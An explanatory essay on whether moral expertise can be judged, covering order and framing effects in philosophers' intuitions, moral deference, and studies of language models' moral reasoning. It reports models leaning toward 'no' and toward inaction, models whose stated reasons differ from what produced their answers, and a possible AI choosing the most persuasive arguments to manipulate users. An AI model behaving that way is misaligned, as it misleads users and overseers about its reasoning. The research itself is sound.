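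People may also become worse at judging their own work when they use AI. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools and let them use ChatGPT. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group from earlier research, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, because strong and weak performers overestimated themselves alike. Those who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately, although the study can't show that the knowledge was the cause.

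## Judging competence where answers cannot be checked

The law-school logic problems that people solved with ChatGPT had an answer key, so researchers could tell who had overestimated their score. Moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress, have no answer key. A philosopher can defend one answer for forty years without events showing that she was wrong, so she gets little of the feedback that teaches a weather forecaster and builds no track record that others can consult. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a language model on such questions, because no program can check its answers and reward the correct ones.

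A few moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, don't help to identify good judges because nearly everyone gets them right. Some moral disputes depend partly on facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, but people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether the death penalty is just.

### Whether philosophers judge better

Philosophers often test a theory against their intuition, or immediate judgement, about an imagined case. Experiments since the early 2000s have found that ordinary people's intuitions vary with things that seem irrelevant, such as the order of the cases. Some philosophers reply that their own training protects them, an argument called the expertise defence. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini recounts their point that nobody distrusts mathematicians because laypeople have poor intuitions about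 infinite series. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) reviewed research on expertise in other fields in *Are philosophers expert intuiters* and doubted the defence, because philosophy probably doesn't give people the right kind of feedback.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested the defence with a famous pair of cases. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, she can stop it only by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. In the experiment that Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, describe, people read such cases in one order or the other and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group who rated the two actions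 the same:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order in which a person reads about the push and the switch can't change whether the two actions are equally bad. Yet it affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the others', and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Most of the change was in judgments of the Switch case. People who had just condemned the push tended to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who had first approved of flipping the switch still condemned the push.

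The order also affected which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing the man is worse. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that, among philosophers who had all read the same cases, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine if they had read the Switch case first, and 46 per cent if they had read the Push case first. When the researchers also reversed a second pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. The order did not affect non-philosophers' views of the doctrine, probably because many of them didn't see how it applied to the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that the philosophers were choosing principles to justify judgements they had already made for other reasons.

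In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to reflect on each case and on different ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long over the first case (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had already held a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the two actions the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the Switch case came second. Among other philosophers it rose from 42 to 52 per cent, though the difference between the two groups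 could be chance.

One earlier result did not replicate. This time 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading the Switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. But the condition closest to the original experiment included only 66 philosophers who did not know of the earlier research, too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke. The evidence that order changes philosophers' judgements of cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

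The 2015 experiment also tested framing, or describing the same options in different words. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options in terms of how many would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79 per cent when they described people dying. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

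These numbers limit how reliable the philosophers could have been, even though nobody knows the right answer. Suppose one programme is the better choice however it is described. If it is the gamble, the philosophers were right 32 per cent of the time with one wording and 79 per cent with the other, or 55.5 per cent on average. If it is the safe programme, they were right 68 and 21 per cent of the time, or 44.5 per cent on average. Both averages are close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The calculation doesn't apply if the programmes are equally good, which is a reasonable view, since each saves 200 people on average.

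### Replies to the experiments

David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have the same effect whether people read it in the first scenario or the second. But people's choices in the second scenario moved towards those that the opposite wording had produced in the first.

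Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from the first case that rightly affects their view of the second. They added that order also affects perception, and nobody stops trusting perception for that reason. Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks experts are unlikely to have learned anything relevant from cases they already knew. He agrees that some order effects are tolerable and that their size matters, but he and Cushman found shifts of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in every kind of case they tried.

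Rini finds the results puzzling because the cases were familiar. If someone asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for more than forty years, whether people should give to the poor, he would remember his answer and would not need a new intuition. Philosophers with settled views about the trolley cases should also have remembered their answers. She therefore suspects that those whose answers changed had never settled on a view, or knew that their reactions varied. If so, the changes would do little harm to philosophy, as long as these philosophers don't base their theories on those reactions.

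The 2015 experiment was partly a response to an early version of this argument, and the philosophers who claimed stable opinions did no better. Rini replied that few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable, so a questionnaire is a poor way to identify stable opinions. That is fair, and a better test would use philosophers who have relied on a particular intuition in their published work. But the result is still evidence against philosophers who trust their intuitions because they feel settled.

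Rini also stresses that only some of the philosophers were affected. She puts the share at 42 per cent for the doctrine of double effect, the difference between 70 and 28. This is a minimum, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Schwitzgebel points out that even a small risk of instability adds up when an argument depends on several judgements. If each of five judgements independently has an 80 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

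Later research has been slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should make the noise when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no significant difference, though Horvath and Wiegmann concede that this advantage might disappear after correcting for testing several biases at once. The philosophers were clearly biased on the classic choice between a safe programme and a gamble.

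Their study also did not find an effect that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported, in which philosophers judged an action differently when they imagined doing it themselves, so the list of biases is not settled. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that experts' judgements about free will were related to their personality, as laypeople's are.

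The experiments are good evidence that training in philosophy gives little protection against order and framing effects in short cases. They are weaker evidence about a book that a philosopher writes over ten years while colleagues criticize every draft. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think that separating the different practices in philosophical work can partly save the expertise defence. A philosopher might be no better than anyone else at judging a new case but much better at noticing that two of her principles conflict, which would be another example of fractionated expertise.

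### Taking a moral expert's word

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers are likely to reach sound conclusions more often than other people, because they know the concepts and arguments and have time to gather facts and think. If so, a nurse might reasonably take an ethicist's advice about switching off a ventilator, as she takes a pharmacist's advice about a dose. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) replies that having time helps someone become an expert but doesn't show that they are one, since a good chess player needs less time than a beginner.

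Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that non-experts have no reliable way to identify moral experts, even if some exist. A nurse can see whether a pharmacist's doses work, but to check an ethicist's conclusions in a similar way, she would need the moral knowledge she hoped to get from him. His doctorate shows that he knows the literature, but other ethicists with the same doctorate disagree with him.

Alison Hills objects to deference even when the expert is known to be reliable. In her 2009 example, a trustworthy friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without further thought. She may now have a true belief, but she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether the same reasons apply to leather shoes. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding and deserves less credit for giving up meat than someone who does so for the right reasons.

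David Enoch defended deference in 2014 by arguing that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. Suppose a minister has to vote on going to war, and knows that a colleague has better judgement about which wars are just. If he follows his own judgement so that he can act with full understanding, he increases the chance that innocent people will die because of his mistake. Enoch seems right about this case, since most people would care more about not being wronged than about whether the person who wronged them understood his reasons. But the argument only works if the minister can tell that his colleague has better judgement, which brings back Cholbi's problem.

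Mintz-Woo tries to avoid the problem by asking less of moral experts. A strong moral expert, in his terms, knows the correct moral theory and draws true conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows several theories that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. She can show a man who thinks only total happiness matters that his theory may require pushing someone in front of a boxcar. He can check her reasoning step by step without knowing which theory is true, then decide for himself whether to accept the conclusion or change his theory. This kind of expertise is modest and believable, but a weak expert can't tell the nurse what to do about the ventilator. Somebody still has to decide which theory has the least bad implications, and that decision may depend on intuitions that change with the order in which cases are presented.

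### Four indirect tests

Someone who has to choose a moral adviser can still look for indirect signs of competence. The simplest is consistency, which an examiner can test by asking a question in two equivalent forms. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the examiner doesn't need to know which. But a bigot who gives the same cruel answer however the question is worded will pass. The test also requires agreement that the two forms are equivalent. Agreement is easy when only the wording changes, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether the Switch and Push cases are equivalent.

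An examiner can also judge an adviser's arguments by checking whether the conclusions follow and whether the adviser has dealt with the obvious objections. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and nobody can check a basic moral premise in the same way. Skill in argument can even help hide bad judgement. In the 2012 experiment, the philosophers knew which principle fitted their judgements of the cases, so when the order of the cases shifted their judgements, their principles shifted too. Their answers would have looked more coherent than the laypeople's, though the order had influenced the philosophers more.

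Agreement between judges seems more promising, provided they are independent and each is right more often than not. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 63 per cent favoured flipping the switch and only 22 per cent favoured pushing the man, even though they were split almost evenly between the three main families of moral theory. But they had read many of the same books and articles, which makes their agreement on the cases weaker evidence. If eleven independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because they all grew up with the same prejudice, the majority is right only about 25 per cent of the time, even though the judges agree just as often.

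The remaining test is success on related questions whose answers can be checked. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that philosophers did better than others on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (Daily Nous, 2022) describes research by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot in which philosophers' judgements about language were not appreciably more accurate than laypeople's. Neither result is much evidence of how well philosophers judge ethical questions, because skills often fail to transfer even between similar tasks. Sneddon (2020) discusses a series of studies by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, which found no evidence that ethicists behave better than other philosophers. But conduct depends on willpower and habit as well as judgement, so a person can know that she ought to visit her mother and still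 not go.

All four tests are more useful for identifying bad judges than for confirming that someone is a good one. An adviser who contradicts himself, argues badly and gets the facts wrong is probably unreliable about ethics too, but an adviser who passes every test could still have started from the wrong premises.

### Acceptable answers and sound reasons

Language models already give moral advice that many people like. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate GPT-4o's answers to dilemmas sent to the ethics column of The New York Times. On average, they rated the model's answers slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the replies by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The ratings measure approval, and a model trained on a great deal of published advice could get approval by imitating that advice.

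In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They recommend testing models on unusual cases that are unlikely to have appeared in training. For example, a man might donate sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A good answer may discuss what it would mean for the child to have a grandfather who is also the biological father. A model that condemns the plan as incest is responding to a superficial resemblance.

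Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant details can change how models compare with people. They scored six leading models, ordinary people and professional philosophers on several parts of moral reasoning, including picking out the relevant features of a case and noticing when important information was missing. On standard short cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. They then wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than people. A typical test case already leaves out most of what doesn't matter, so the model has less to sort through. Someone who asks for advice about a real quarrel with her sister is unlikely to leave out the irrelevant details.

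Other researchers mark the reasoning separately from the verdict. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, code and science did not predict their scores on MoReBench, which suggests that checkable subjects are a poor test of moral competence. The criteria reward a model for raising the right considerations, but a model can raise them all and still weigh them badly.

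Consistency tests have exposed failures that a single question would miss. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague's fraud and when they ask whether to keep quiet about it. The models also favoured doing nothing more than people did when acting and not acting would both cause harm. The researchers trace these biases to the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

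A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025) gave models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. This resembles what Schwitzgebel suspects of philosophers. Even reasoning written before an answer isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached it.

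An examiner can test a stated reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. Suppose a model's answer is that a doctor must tell a patient about his cancer, and its stated reason is that the patient would want to know. The examiner can add that the patient has asked not to be told. If the model gives the same answer with no new reason, the stated reason was probably not the real one. This test can show whether the model's answers depend on its stated reasons, but people still have to judge whether those reasons are good.

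### Technology before philosophy

Weak tests matter more if AI systems will face philosophical questions that people haven't answered. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for years that they will. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claims that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He first proposed three ways to do this. People could answer the questions and program the answers into AI, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that instead, or have AI learn the reasoning from people. He later added two more. Humanity could halt technological progress for a long period of reflection, or AI systems could obey and protect their users until the questions were settled. He thinks competition and the difficulty of coordinating make all five likely to go wrong.

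Dai also worries that AI will advance technology faster than philosophy. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Some lag seems likely because programs can check code and proofs, and customers pay for them. The lag would matter most where new technology forces a decision. For instance, if AI made digital minds cheap to create, people might create billions before anyone knew whether such minds can suffer.

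Shmi, a commenter on Dai's essay, objected to claims outside mathematics that something can happen in only so many ways. Dai later added two ways to his list, which suggests that it may still be incomplete. Another objection is that philosophy may benefit from the skills that models learn elsewhere, since it consists largely of written argument. The description of Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill lists "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy" as one of the topics. That is some evidence against a large lag, but a philosopher who finds a model's arguments helpful can't easily tell whether they lead towards the truth.

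People have also managed to live with unsettled philosophical questions through centuries of technological change, so Dai's argument is most convincing for irreversible decisions. His prediction of a lag is plausible, but it will be hard to test because there is no test of philosophical competence.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, is more optimistic about AI systems' ability. He thinks advanced AI will probably become capable of good philosophy without special effort. He is also concerned with whether it will be disposed to do philosophy in a way people would endorse after careful reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. AI systems will need this disposition to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar situations. For example, a future system might be able to predict which of a thousand true arguments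 would persuade a particular user. Most people think lying to her would be wrong, but they have never had to decide whether choosing the most effective true argument would be manipulation.

Carlsmith accepts that there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept, and that human-like philosophy may just reflect how humans happen to think. Someone who believes in objective moral truths will object that AI should aim at those truths, since careful people have reflected and still defended slavery. A LessWrong reader asked whether Carlsmith thinks a pause in AI development would be better but is impossible. The need for human-like philosophy also depends on how people use AI, because a system that leaves the hard questions to people doesn't need to answer them as well. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith argued that even systems with alien motivations could follow instructions safely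 in the situations that matter.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments raise a further difficulty for his proposal. If people's conclusions depend on the order in which they consider the cases, there may be no single answer that humans would endorse on reflection. Longer reflection might remove the effect of order, or it might lead people to build a theory on whichever case they considered first. Developers could look for the same problem in AI by giving copies of a model the same cases in different orders, letting each copy reason for a long time, and comparing the principles they reach. If the copies disagreed, developers would know that the order had influenced the result, but would still have to decide which copy to trust.
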